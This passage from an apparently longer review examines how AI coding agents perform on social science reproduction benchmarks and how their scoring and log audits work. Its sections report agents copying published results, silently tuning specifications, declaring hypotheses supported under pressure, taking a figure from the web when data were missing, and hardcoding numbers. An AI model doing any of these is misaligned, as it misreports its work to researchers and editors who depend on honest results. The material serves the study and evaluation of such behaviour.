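| Code, data and paper | 19 of 30 (46% to 78%) | 27 of 30 (74% to 97%) |
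| Code, data, paper and confirmatory prompt | 21 of 30 (52% to 83%) | 18 of 30 (42% to 75%) |

If the 30 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as Claude Code's drop from 30 to 19 about 0.03% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The probability is 24% for Codex's drop from 30 to 27, so the paper may have had no effect on Codex. Claude Code's change from 19 to 21 could easily be chance. A difference as large as Codex's drop from 27 to 18 would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time.

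The answers aren't independent, however, because the same ten tasks recur in every run. Codex's three errors with the paper could all come from one task, while Claude Code's eleven must come from at least four. In the worst case, an agent always gives the same answer to the same task, and each cell has only ten independent answers. The probability of seeing Claude Code's fall from ten to about six by chance would then be about 9%, and Codex's fall from nine to six about 30%.

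There is therefore fairly good evidence that access to the paper misled Claude Code, but the evidence that the confirmatory prompt did further harm is weaker and comes only from Codex.

A possible reason, which the researchers suggest, is that pressure to reach a goal kept Codex working through errors that would otherwise have stopped it. Its failures nearly disappeared, which supports this explanation, and an agent that always produces an answer will also produce one when the data are missing. But Codex would have got the same scores if it had copied more numbers from the paper. Its accuracy on the 211 answerable tasks rose from about 64.2% with the paper to 74.8% with the confirmatory prompt, and a copied number is correct on all of them. Altering the numbers in the PDF would separate the two explanations, because a copied answer would then differ from a computed one.

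### What missing data can't show about a mismatch

Alizadeh and colleagues illustrate their worry about confirmatory prompts with a case in which the code gives an effect of 0.12 (*p* = 0.08) but the paper reports 0.18 (*p* = 0.03). An agent trying to match the paper could add or drop control variables, exclude some respondents or redefine a variable until it got 0.18. Social scientists call each set of such choices a specification, and trying many of them to find a welcome result is specification search. Silent tuning is specification search that the agent doesn't disclose.

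SocSci-Repro-Bench contains no case like this. The researchers removed every result on which the code and paper disagreed, and on the ten non-reproducible tasks the agent lacks the data it would need to search specifications. The experiments show agents giving a number when they should have reported missing data. The paper's abstract says the prompt can nudge agents towards specification search, but the experiments don't show this.

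For the invented image classifier, the equivalent task would be to report its accuracy when the test images are missing. An agent that has computed 76.1% and can see 79.4% in the paper is in a different position because it has its own result to report. It might be less likely to copy the published figure, or more likely to tune its run to match it. SocSci-Repro-Bench also requires a single answer to each question and scores only that answer, so an agent would get no credit for adding that the code and paper disagree.

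### Removing titles and authors from CORE-Bench

Seeing a paper's title and its authors' names may be enough to influence an agent. In CORE-Bench, the agent can see both. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex on the benchmark's 28 social science papers, which supply 54 tasks, and both agents scored 100%. When they removed the identifying details and ran the tasks again, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. When a paper counted as correct only if every task was correct, the scores were 81.0% and 69.0%.

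They conclude that agents that can identify a paper may retrieve or infer its answers instead of computing them, which inflates their scores. This is plausible, but the two agents lost points in different ways. Out of 162 answers per agent over three runs, Codex lost 38 when names were removed, about 27 of them because it failed to produce an answer. Removing names can mean editing scripts and file paths, which can break code, so some of those failures may be side effects of the editing. That explanation works less well for Claude Code, which lost 18 answers but failed to produce one only about twice. In the other 16 cases, it gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly when the names were visible.

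An agent can also learn what a study is about from its title, which could help it choose the right output without recalling any result. CORE-Bench takes its answer key from the code's output, so a remembered number earns credit only if it matches that output. The perfect scores with names visible are still hard to trust, because they depended on information that an agent shouldn't need to run the code.

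### Agents whose own numbers disagree with the paper

A companion study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), comes closer to the case of the 76.1%. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex, using the newer models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to obtain 72 coefficients from a 2014 sociology paper. The paper, by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, examines whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Every agent had the data. Some also had a description of the methods, some had that and the published table of results, and some had the original code as well.

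For each coefficient, the researchers checked the odds ratio (how much a factor multiplies the odds of an outcome), the z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the stars that mark statistical significance. They required the odds ratio and z-score to match the paper's to three decimal places.

| Materials besides the data | All three values match: Claude Code | All three values match: Codex | Odds ratio matches: Claude Code | Odds ratio matches: Codex |
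|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Below 1% | 1.1% | 17.2% | 58.1% |
| Methods and published results | Below 1% | 39.4% | 14.7% | 56.9% |
| Methods, published results and code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the agents had a file containing every number they had to obtain, so an agent that copied the table would have scored 100%. But Claude Code almost never matched all three values, and its odds ratios matched no more often than when it had only the methods. When it had data to analyse, it generally submitted its own numbers, even where they differed from the published ones.

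The differences arose because the paper doesn't explain four decisions about preparing the data, such as how to treat a code of 999,996 that stands for "no answer" in the income variable. Different reasonable choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. The agents still got the broad finding right. When they had the methods, more than 91% of their coefficients agreed with the paper in sign and significance.

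Codex's rise from 1.1% to 39.4% is harder to interpret. Alizadeh and colleagues describe five runs in this condition, though their methods section gives ten. Two of the runs matched at least 95.8% of the odds ratios and z-scores, and two others matched almost none. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the successful runs recovered the calculation and rounding rules of Stata, the statistics package that the original authors used. The published table may have made this possible, since an agent can try different routines until one reproduces the printed z-scores. Such a search is diagnosis if the agent reports it and silent tuning otherwise, although here it would have led to the method the original authors used.

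Codex could also have copied the table in those runs, but a misprint counts against this. One coefficient in the paper has two stars, although its z-score of 2.458 should have only one by the paper's own key. According to the researchers, this caused a mismatch in every reproduction, even the otherwise perfect ones with full access to the original materials. An agent that copied the whole table would have copied both stars, but it could have copied only the numbers and worked out the stars itself, so the misprint doesn't rule out copying.

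These results suggest that an agent with data to analyse is less likely to copy than one with nothing to compute. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and this one covers a single paper. The scores measure only the coefficients, not whether an agent that submitted a mismatched number said so in its report.

### Pressing for a conclusion

The SocSci-Repro-Bench researchers cite an earlier experiment by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), as evidence that prompt wording affects specification search. P-hacking means searching for an analysis that makes a result statistically significant. According to a summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the two agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, under increasing pressure to find one.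 Both kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But they searched systematically through specifications when the prompt presented this as a way of reporting uncertainty. Their estimates were inflated more where the study design left the analyst more choices.

The confirmatory prompt in SocSci-Repro-Bench opens with the same appeal to uncertainty. Alizadeh and colleagues used similar wording in the companion study, this time giving the agents data to search. They asked each agent to design and run its own test of whether immigration reduces support for social policy, 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with an instruction to explore alternatives and select the results closest to that hypothesis. The agents already had a rule against tuning their results. They had also been told that the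 original study found no general effect, so the second prompt pushed them towards the hypothesis and away from the published finding.

With the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code's estimates changed little, but it declared the hypothesis supported much more often. The share of its estimates that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% with the neutral prompt to 26.0% with the confirmatory one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18. For Codex, that number rose from 3 to 5.

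Claude Code changed its verdict mostly by dropping its own rule for deciding whether the hypothesis was supported. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had set before seeing any results, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 2 of 20 did. It rarely loosened a rule it had written down, although in one run it treated *p* = 0.10 as support.

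In another set of runs, the researchers told the agents to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Average estimates barely moved. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, and these increases could be due to chance. Telling Claude Code to select favourable results had a much larger effect.

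The equivalent failure in a replication would be an agent that correctly reports 76.1% and then concludes that it has confirmed the paper's result. A grader who compared only the numbers would record that the agent honestly reported a mismatch, even though anyone who read only the conclusion would think the result had replicated.

Balani and Panda tested this last step on its own. They gave a language model a finished summary of a study's results, so it had nothing to rerun or tune, and varied the results and the prompt. They collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in total, and had an LLM judge compare them with the correct interpretation. In one prompt, they asked for the most persuasive case that the findings were important. With this prompt, 3% of the responses misstated the finding when the summary described a real effect, and none did when it described an apparent effect explained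 by the length of the answers or a large study with no effect.

When the study was too small to support any conclusion, the judge marked all 30 responses wrong. Most of them correctly declined to claim an effect but then treated its absence as established, which 24 observations could not show. Much of the 100% error rate therefore comes from the judge's strict definition of an error.

When prompted for brutal criticism, the model made the opposite error, casting unwarranted doubt on a real and consistent effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under a neutral prompt. An editor who asks an agent to be as sceptical as possible about a replication may therefore get objections even when the replication matched the original result.

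## Tests built on results known to be flawed or not to replicate

An agent that gets 76.1% where the paper reports 79.4% has to work out whether the fault is its own or the paper's. CORE-Bench can't test this because it includes only papers that reproduce. SocSci-Repro-Bench has ten non-reproducible tasks, but an agent can pass them by noticing that a file is missing. A harder test uses papers in which people have already found errors, or claims that people have already tried and failed to replicate. The answer key then contains some bad results, and an agent can earn points for flagging them.

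### Grading a paper from 1 to 4

*REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 112 social science papers, each with a public report by people who tried to reproduce it. Ninety-two of them come from a project in which 347 social scientists re-examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. Many of those papers held up, so Hu and colleagues added 20 with known problems: 11 from Institute for Replication discussion papers, 7 from a database of retracted papers and 2 from Twitter threads.

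The agent gets the paper, the authors' code and data, and a list of the findings to check. It returns a single whole number:

| Score | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The major findings are irreproducible | 20 |
| 2 | The code has minor errors or inconsistencies, but the findings stand | 36 |
| 3 | There are minor reporting problems, such as rounding errors | 8 |
| 4 | The major findings are fully reproducible | 48 |

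A team of five took the correct scores from the human reports and settled each by consensus. One paper got a 3 because its authors apparently rounded 3.848 to 3.85 and then to 3.9.

A paper can deserve a 1 even if its code prints the published numbers. Hu and colleagues cite a study of housing discrimination whose code gave the same value, zero, to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other" in a variable for race. When other researchers corrected the error, the main findings changed significantly. The uncorrected code would presumably still produce the published table, so an agent that compared the numbers without reading the code would miss the error and call the paper sound.

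The three existing agents that Hu and colleagues tested all ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The best was the CORE-Bench team's agent, which gave the correct score for 21.4% of the papers, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. Much of the shortfall came from papers for which it returned no valid score. Of the 52 papers it did score, it got 24 (46%) right.

Hu and colleagues then improved this agent with extra instructions. They gave it a workflow (read the paper, inspect the code, run it, compare the results), warned it about common mistakes, and told it to write down a dummy score first so that there would always be something to grade. Accuracy rose to 36.6%. The new agent gave valid scores for 104 papers and got 41 of those right, or 39%, so the gain came from scoring more papers rather than judging them more accurately. A dummy score that the agent never revises is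 also indistinguishable from one it reached by assessing the paper.

An agent that gave every paper a 4 without opening it would be right 42.9% of the time and beat them all.

REPRO-Bench rewards only detection, so an agent that gives a paper a score of 1 because it found the coding error gets the same credit as one that gives it a 1 because it couldn't install the software.

### When a failed run becomes a verdict on the paper

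The three original agents did best on papers that deserved a 4. Hu and colleagues read the logs of the cases in which these agents had rated an irreproducible paper fully reproducible. The agent had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42% of these cases. The agents also gave fully reproducible papers a 1, most often because they couldn't find a file. In one case, two agents concluded that data were missing without searching the package, which contained all the data in another folder.

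A later agent erred mainly in this second direction. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, divided the work among several agents, still running on GPT-4o. One set of agents runs the code and saves the results as files, and another agent compares those files with the paper. PaperRepro gave the correct score for 44.6% of the REPRO-Bench papers, two papers more than the strategy of always answering 4. Its verdicts on whether the major findings reproduce at all break down as follows:

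| Correct score | PaperRepro gave a 1 | PaperRepro gave a 2, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 papers) | 17 | 3 |
| 2, 3 or 4 (92 papers) | 32 | 60 |

PaperRepro identified 85% of the irreproducible papers, but only 17 of the 49 papers it labeled irreproducible (35%) actually were.

Zhang and colleagues examined the 32 false verdicts. In 14 cases the agent had failed to set up the software, and in 7 it had run the wrong script or run the scripts in the wrong order. In 6 the code ran, but the agent hadn't saved the output it needed or couldn't tell which output belonged to which finding. Two more cases were failed repairs and one was a timeout. In the last two, the benchmark's label may be wrong. So in 30 of the 32 cases the agent had no usable result to compare with the paper, and it scored the paper as if the comparison had failed.

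In those cases, an editor would want the agent to report "I could not run this code", but the scale has no score for that, and an agent that leaves the score out gets no credit. The format therefore encourages an agent to judge the paper when it knows only that it could not run the code.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the papers by how hard the code was to run, and the false verdicts were concentrated in the hardest group. Among papers whose major findings do reproduce, PaperRepro wrongly gave 3 of the 22 in the easiest group a score of 1, compared with 20 of the 38 in the hardest. Newer agents would probably make fewer errors of this kind, since Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the SocSci-Repro-Bench tasks right. That result doesn't show that they would be better at spotting a miscoded variable in a script that runs without errors.

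The labels have errors too. Zhang and colleagues audited all 112 papers and found problems with 13. Some labels reflected faults in parts of the paper that the agent wasn't told to check. With the labels corrected, PaperRepro's accuracy rose to 50.9%, compared with 45.5% for always answering 4.

### What a flag is worth

An editor can receive more wrong flags than right ones from an agent that catches most flawed papers and wrongly flags few sound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal gives an agent 100 papers, 10 of which are flawed. The agent flags 8 of the flawed papers (80%) and 9 of the 90 sound ones (10%), so 9 of its 17 flags are wrong.

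The reason is that sound papers outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. If *b* is the share of papers that are flawed, *r* the share of flawed papers that the agent catches, and *f* the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags, then the share of its flags that are right is

*r* · *b* / (*r* · *b* + *f* · (1 − *b*))

The result depends heavily on *b*. The table applies the formula to the invented agent and to PaperRepro, counting a score of 1 as a flag and assuming its error rates would be the same on other papers.

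| Share of papers that are flawed | Flags that are right: invented agent (*r* = 80%, *f* = 10%) | Flags that are right: PaperRepro (*r* = 85%, *f* = 35%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 71% |
| 10% | 47% | 21% |
| 2% | 14% | 5% |

Benchmark designers such as Hu and colleagues add flawed papers because a test with only two or three of them would measure very little. This makes flawed papers more common in the benchmark than in ordinary use, where an agent's flags will therefore usually be less reliable.

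Missed flaws cause a different problem. The hypothetical agent passes 83 papers, 2 of which are flawed. Passing those two is worse than leaving them unchecked, because readers may believe that someone has verified them.

Neither problem shows up in overall accuracy. The invented agent judges 89 of the 100 papers correctly, one fewer than a useless agent that never flagged anything.

Getting 8 of 17 flags right is useful if a person checks every flagged paper, because the journal then finds 8 of the 10 flawed papers with 17 checks instead of 100. If the journal acts on the flags without checking them, nine groups of authors have to defend sound work. Some of the falsifications reported for ICML 2026 papers are already in dispute.

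### Comparing the paper with the code

In SciCoQA, Baumgärtner and Gurevych give a language model a paper's text and code and ask it to list the places where the two disagree. The model doesn't run the code, so it can't mistake a failed installation for a flawed paper. The benchmark contains 92 real discrepancies, of which the best models found 46.7%, and 543 artificial ones, which the researchers created by having GPT-5 make small changes to working code. A discrepancy has to alter the method itself, so they don't count ordinary bugs or settings that a user can change to match the paper.

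A model earns credit only if it describes the specific discrepancy listed in the answer key, and an LLM judge decides whether the descriptions match. This demands more than a score from 1 to 4 but less than a full diagnosis, because the model doesn't have to show that the discrepancy changed any result.

The main score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that lists more discrepancies has a better chance of naming the right one. GPT-5 Mini, one of the two best models, listed 5.3 per paper on average. The larger GPT-5 listed 4.6 and found slightly fewer of the real discrepancies.

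Baumgärtner and Gurevych measured false alarms separately. They took 20 papers from fields they knew well and checked by hand every discrepancy that three models had reported and that wasn't in the answer key. Many were genuine. Adding these to the known ones, and leaving out minor ones, gave 129 discrepancies against which to score the models:

| Model | Reported discrepancies that are genuine | Genuine discrepancies found |
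|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The model that found the most problems also raised the most false alarms. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, often misread the code, for instance by not matching a variable in the code to the symbol for the same thing in the paper. Some of GPT-5's errors came from wrong assumptions about what functions in outside libraries do.

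These false alarm rates look far better than PaperRepro's, but they were measured on papers that make a low rate easier to achieve. All 20 papers contain genuine discrepancies, with an average of more than six each. On papers whose code matches the text, every reported discrepancy would be a false alarm. The figures for discrepancies found are probably too high as well, because the 129 include only those that a person or one of the three models had already noticed.

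Models had the most trouble with code that does something the paper doesn't mention. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest this is because a reader can look in the code for each step the paper describes, but checking the code against the paper is harder, since code is full of details that a paper may properly leave out. An unmentioned step is one possible explanation for the invented classifier's missing 3.3 points.

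They consider misses more serious than false alarms for this kind of checking, since a person can discard a false alarm but would be falsely reassured by a miss. That is right when someone has time to review the list. Someone reviewing GPT-5's list would discard about one item in eight and still not know about half the discrepancies.

### Claims that failed on new data

A claim can also fail when the original code and data contain no errors. The effect may have been a fluke of one sample, or it may not hold for other people or other years. Researchers have to repeat the analysis on new data to find out.

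*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 claims from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA in which teams of researchers tried to replicate published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Each team specified its criteria for success in advance, typically a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By the benchmark's count, 20 claims met their criteria and 19 did not.

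The agent goes through the same stages as the human teams, and Nguyen and colleagues grade 3,128 checkpoints along the way:

| Stage | What the agent does | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Records the study's claim, data, method and results | 936 |
| Web search | Looks for new data online | 86 |
| Design | Writes a plan for the replication | 1,170 |
| Execution | Runs the analysis and fixes errors | 390 |
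| Interpretation | Compares the results with the original and reports departures from the plan | 507 |
| Outcome | Decides whether the criteria are met | 39 |

No model found all the required data sources for more than 3 of the 19 claims in this part of the test. This doesn't affect the later stages, because every agent then gets the data that the human team used. The outcome checkpoint therefore tests whether the agent reaches the same conclusion as the human team from the same data, which doesn't establish whether the claim itself is true.

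GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims, o3 on 26, GPT-4o on 24 and GPT-5 Mini on 19. GPT-5 Mini's score is about what random guessing would get. Because there were so few claims, GPT-5's 77% agreement rate has a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 87%.

Nguyen and colleagues report only averages over both outcomes, without separate results for the 19 claims that didn't meet their criteria, so we can't tell how agents interpret failed replications. GPT-5's averages are arithmetically impossible with a split of 20 and 19, but they fit a split of 18 and 21 exactly. On that split, GPT-5 was right about 16 of the 18 claims with one outcome and 14 of the 21 with the other. The averages don't show which group is which, so GPT-5 could have either accepted a third of the failed replications as successes or rejected a third of the successful ones.

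The agents scored much higher on interpretation than on agreement about outcomes. With GPT-4o as judge, GPT-5 scored 91 out of 100 for interpretation and o3 scored 95, although o3 got four more outcomes wrong. The scores also depend on the judge, falling to 77 for GPT-5 and 72 for o3 when GPT-5 did the judging. An agent can evidently write an account that mostly resembles the human report and still get the conclusion wrong.

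One of GPT-4o's runs shows how this can happen. The agent was translating an analysis from the programming language R into Python. It had read the original script, which loaded a file called "data_clean_5pct", but its own version left out the loading step and crashed. To fix the crash, it added a line that loaded "data_clean" instead. A file with that name also existed, so the program ran without an error and produced the wrong result. Neither the agent nor someone who read only its conclusion would have had reason to suspect the fix.

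An agent may also decide that its run was inconclusive, for example because the code never worked. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a wrong outcome, which rewards guessing, as CORE-Bench's scoring does. An agent that honestly reports an inconclusive run can still earn some credit at the interpretation stage, where the checkpoints cover how it handled failed runs and how closely it followed its plan. REPRO-Bench has no such checkpoints.

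### Restoring the published output

In the remaining test of this kind, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026, *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*) planted the faults themselves. They started with five social science papers whose R code reproduces the published results, and made 130 broken copies, each with one or more errors. The mildest errors are wrong file paths, missing packages and typos. In the most severe cases, they removed part of the analysis. In one copy, they replaced the body of a function that should interpolate between data points with a single line that stops the program with the message "Not implemented".

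A repair succeeds if the script runs to the end and reproduces the original output. Shah and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-Coder attempt repairs in three ways. In one, they sent the model the script, the error messages, the paper and the other scripts, and ran whatever it sent back, up to five times. In the other two, the model worked inside a coding agent, either OpenCode or Claude Code, which could open files and rerun the analysis itself.

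| Errors in the code | Prompts only | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong paths, missing packages, typos | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Outdated packages, missing variables, small gaps | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing functions or blocks of analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The same model did far better when it could inspect its environment and try again. This is useful evidence about repair, a large part of any real reproduction. If PaperRepro had been better at repair, its 14 setup failures might not have become false verdicts.

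But the score doesn't depend on whether an agent discloses its changes to the code. With the script that lacks an interpolation function, one agent could write the function and report that the original code lacked it, that it wrote a replacement based on the paper, and that the output now matches. Another could write the same function and report only that the result reproduces. Both agents would succeed. An agent that stopped and reported that nobody can obtain the result from this code without writing part of the analysis would fail, though a journal editor would want to know that.

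Shah and colleagues asked the coding agents for "a clear summary of the changes" and the reasons for them, and for a file containing either "Reproduced" or "Not Reproduced". Neither the summary nor the verdict counts towards success, and the results don't include how often the verdict was wrong. Every script once produced the published output, so "Reproduced" is the correct verdict whenever an agent does the task well, and assuming that the paper is correct never misleads the agent.

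The planted errors are easier to notice than many real ones because they stop the script from running. In the project that supplied most of the REPRO-Bench papers, a quarter of the papers had coding errors, not counting missing packages and wrong file paths. A script with such an error can still run, as the one with the miscoded race variable did, so an agent that is good at making scripts run would have had no crash to fix.

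The setup also gave agents a chance to cheat. They could open the folder containing the expected output, but were told not to until the repaired script had run. After that, an agent whose replacement function gave the wrong numbers could look at the right ones and adjust the function to match. Shah and colleagues inspected the logs and found that no agent had read the folder before completing its repair. They acknowledge that only the instruction kept the agents out, and plan to store the answers where agents can't access them.

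## Audits of logs and code: shortcuts, hardcoded values and copied answers

Shah and colleagues had to read their agents' logs to find out whether the agents had looked at the answers early. The scores didn't show this, because a correct number earns the same points whether the agent computed it or found it in a file. An agent's log records the commands it ran, the files it opened and the web pages it fetched. In two larger audits from 2026, researchers had language models read hundreds of logs or sets of scripts, and checked some of the results by hand.

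### How near-perfect scores exposed faults in CORE-Bench

In 2024, the best agent completed 21% of the tasks on CORE-Bench's hardest level. Agents often failed early because they couldn't install compatible versions of the software. The researcher Nicholas Carlini later found errors in the grading and submitted a scaffold based on Claude Code. With a few of those errors corrected, it scored close to 100%.

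An agent that gets this far can run into faults in a task that weaker agents never reach. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, therefore examined logs for the 45 tasks on that level. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model reads each log and flags anything that fits a written description. What they looked for depended on the grade:

| Grade | Question about the log |
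|---|---|
| Incorrect | Did the agent in fact solve the task and give a defensible answer? |
| Correct | Did the agent fail to reproduce the paper properly, or do the wrong final calculation? |
| Either | Could the agent get the answer from a file that existed before it ran anything? |

The researchers then read the logs of every task that was marked incorrect or that the model had flagged. If an agent had scored by guessing or by using an existing file, they removed or rewrote the question. If it had run only the part of the code it needed, they left the task alone, because the agent had still computed the answer. If it had done everything right but lost the point, they corrected the question or the grading.

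They found shortcuts in 20 tasks and errors in 15. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 had at least one of these problems. In one task with a shortcut, an agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot. The plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order, so an agent could work out the label without producing the plot. In another, the agent could get the answer by counting rows in a table that came with the code.

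Of the 15 tasks with errors, seven had faulty grading, four were impossible to solve, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had the wrong answer in the key. In one case, CORE-Bench's developers had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. After the grader marked several agents wrong for no visible reason, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. The error was in the benchmark, so an agent would have been right to trust its own result over the expected one.

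Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 new ones. The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks.

The count of 20 covers tasks in which a shortcut was available, not runs in which an agent took one. The strongest agents evidently didn't need shortcuts, since on the corrected benchmark Opus 4.6 scored 100% in the CORE-Bench team's own scaffold and several versions of Codex scored 97.4%. The corrections may have favoured the agents slightly, because the researchers read every log behind an incorrect answer but only the flagged logs behind correct ones. They were therefore more likely to notice a fault that lowered an agent's score than a shortcut that raised it. They expect to find more faults and plan to keep updating the benchmark.

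### The empty data folder

One task required the agent to run a paper's classification code and report the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. In the CORE-Bench team's scaffold, GPT-5.4 found no data in the data folder because a fault in the test setup had left the folder's links pointing to a directory that didn't exist.

GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's reported results instead of repairing the links. It submitted an AUC from a different experimental condition, which the grader marked wrong.

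Opus 4.6 ran into the same kind of fault in the same scaffold. It found that the links pointed to another agent run's directory and replaced them with links to the right place. It then installed the missing software, ran the code and got the correct value.

GPT-5.4 was capable of similar work. In Codex, the code crashed after starting because the path to the agent's folder was longer than the operating system allows for a certain kind of connection between processes. GPT-5.4 traced the crash to the path length, changed one setting so the program didn't need those connections, and ran it to the end. The same model copied a number when run in another scaffold, but these are single runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

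GPT-5.4's copied AUC failed only because it was for the wrong condition. CORE-Bench would have accepted a copied AUC for the right condition if it matched the code's output. The answer file contains only the value, so only the log could have shown whether it was copied or computed. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 fixed the crash and computed the correct AUC, but it ran out of time before submitting it and also scored zero.

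Nadgir and colleagues sorted the 56 failures in 390 such runs by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 18 |
| Out of time | 17 |
| Gave up without an answer | 7 |
| Couldn't install the software | 6 |
| Fell back on reading an image or searching the web | 5 |
| Rounding or format | 3 |

Copying from the web can account for at most five of these failures. But this count excludes the 334 passes, which could include correct numbers copied from the web. When agents abandoned the code and fell back on a vision model to read the answer from an image, they were right about 60% of the time.

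Agents that found the cause of a problem and made a targeted fix passed in 95.2% of 269 runs, compared with 67.8% of the 59 runs in which they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. Harder tasks probably force more rewrites, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

### Why low confidence is a poor flag

An agent that could tell when it had gone wrong could warn the user without anyone reading its log. To test whether agents can tell, Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex agents five more times each and asked them at the end of each run how confident they were. The agents' average confidence was 32.1%, but 93% of their answers were correct.

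No agent's confidence ratings clearly did better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a bigger problem than the ratings being too low on average, which could be fixed by adding 61 points to each. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right. An agent that computed the correct value after a difficult installation would report low confidence because of the earlier failures.

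If an editor flags low-confidence answers, but wrong answers are no more likely than right ones to get a low rating, then *r* and *f* in the earlier formula are equal. The share of flagged answers that are wrong is then *b*, the share of all answers that are wrong, which here is 7% at any threshold. Checking the 50 least confident answers out of 100 would find, on average, half of the seven errors, the same as checking 50 at random.

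There were few errors to detect, so the test could have missed a weak signal. If each agent attempted all 39 tasks every time, about 68 of 975 answers were wrong, and many of those probably came from the same few tasks. A percentage is also a crude form of self-report. A sentence such as "The data folder was empty, so I took this figure from the web" would show the editor what to check, but the confidence ratings don't measure how often agents write sentences like that.

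### Hiding the published results

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tried to prevent copying by hiding the published results from agents. In early versions of their test, agents could see the results and would "often copy them directly", according to a footnote that gives no count. In the study of the 2014 immigration paper, by contrast, Claude Code had the published table and still submitted its own, different numbers.

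In the final version, a language model reads each paper, describes its methods without the findings, and makes a blank copy of every results table. The agent gets these and the original data, and writes Python code to fill in the tables. It doesn't get the paper, the results or the authors' code, and it isn't allowed to search the web. Because the agent writes new code, this is a replication, although Kohler and colleagues call it reproduction.

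They tested seven combinations of model and scaffold on 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The best, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced. More than 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones, using each paper's standard errors.

The paper and the authors' code were on the same machine, outside the agent's folder, so the researchers audited what the agent accessed. A program extracted every file path and web address from the logs and sorted them into allowed and forbidden. The researchers then used GPT-5.4-mini to search the logs for breaches. It flagged too many, so they inspected the severe cases themselves and reran any in which the agent had broken the rules. Because they replaced those runs, the final results can't show how often agents broke the rules.

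### What the hardcoding audit found

In the second audit, GPT-5.4-mini checked all the Python scripts from each run for numbers that appear in the output as results but that the code never computes from the data. It rated 293 runs clean and 42 (12.5%) not clean. The clean runs had an average grade of 3.03 and the others 2.55, on a scale from 0 (F) to 5 (A).

Kohler and colleagues warn that the comparison can't show whether hardcoding raises grades. An agent is more likely to write in a number when it can't compute one, so hardcoding may be common on hard papers and among weak agents, where grades would be low anyway. A fair test would compare runs of the same agent on the same paper, with and without hardcoding.

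The agents also didn't have the published results, so any value they hardcoded had to be a guess, a placeholder or something the model remembered from training, and would usually be wrong. An agent that can see 79.4% in the paper can hardcode that exact number. The lower grades are therefore weak evidence about benchmarks such as PaperBench, where the agent has the paper.

The grading rule matters too. Kohler and colleagues leave missing values out of a table's average, which makes a blank better than a bad guess. Suppose a table has ten cells, and the agent computes eight almost perfectly but can't compute the other two. If it leaves them blank, its average is 5, an A. If it invents two values that are far off, each earns an E, worth 1 point, and the average becomes

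(8 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 4.2

which is a B. If blanks counted as zero, the honest agent would average 4.0 and the inventive one would beat it. Kohler and colleagues also report grades calculated in this second way. Leaving out blanks has a cost, since an agent could raise its average by skipping any cell it was unsure of. The share of cells that agents filled in ranged from 66% to 90%.

The 42 runs are all those the auditor did not rate clean. That group covers every level of severity, as well as runs labeled separately because their scripts are missing or incomplete, so 42 is not a count of proven fabrications. The auditor can also be wrong. When Chan and colleagues checked the flags their own language model raised on MLE-bench, all of them were false.

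In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 compared the agents' code with the authors' code to explain why results differed. People reviewed 53 of the differences it reported and confirmed 49 as meaningful, but they accepted its account of where the error came from (the agent, the paper or an earlier step) in only 33 of those 49 cases and were unsure about 10. People also find this hard to judge, as two of the reviewers agreed on the source in only 13 of the 27 differences they both reviewed.

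### Rates that can't be ranked

The audits produced very different percentages, partly because they counted different things:

| Benchmark | Count | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
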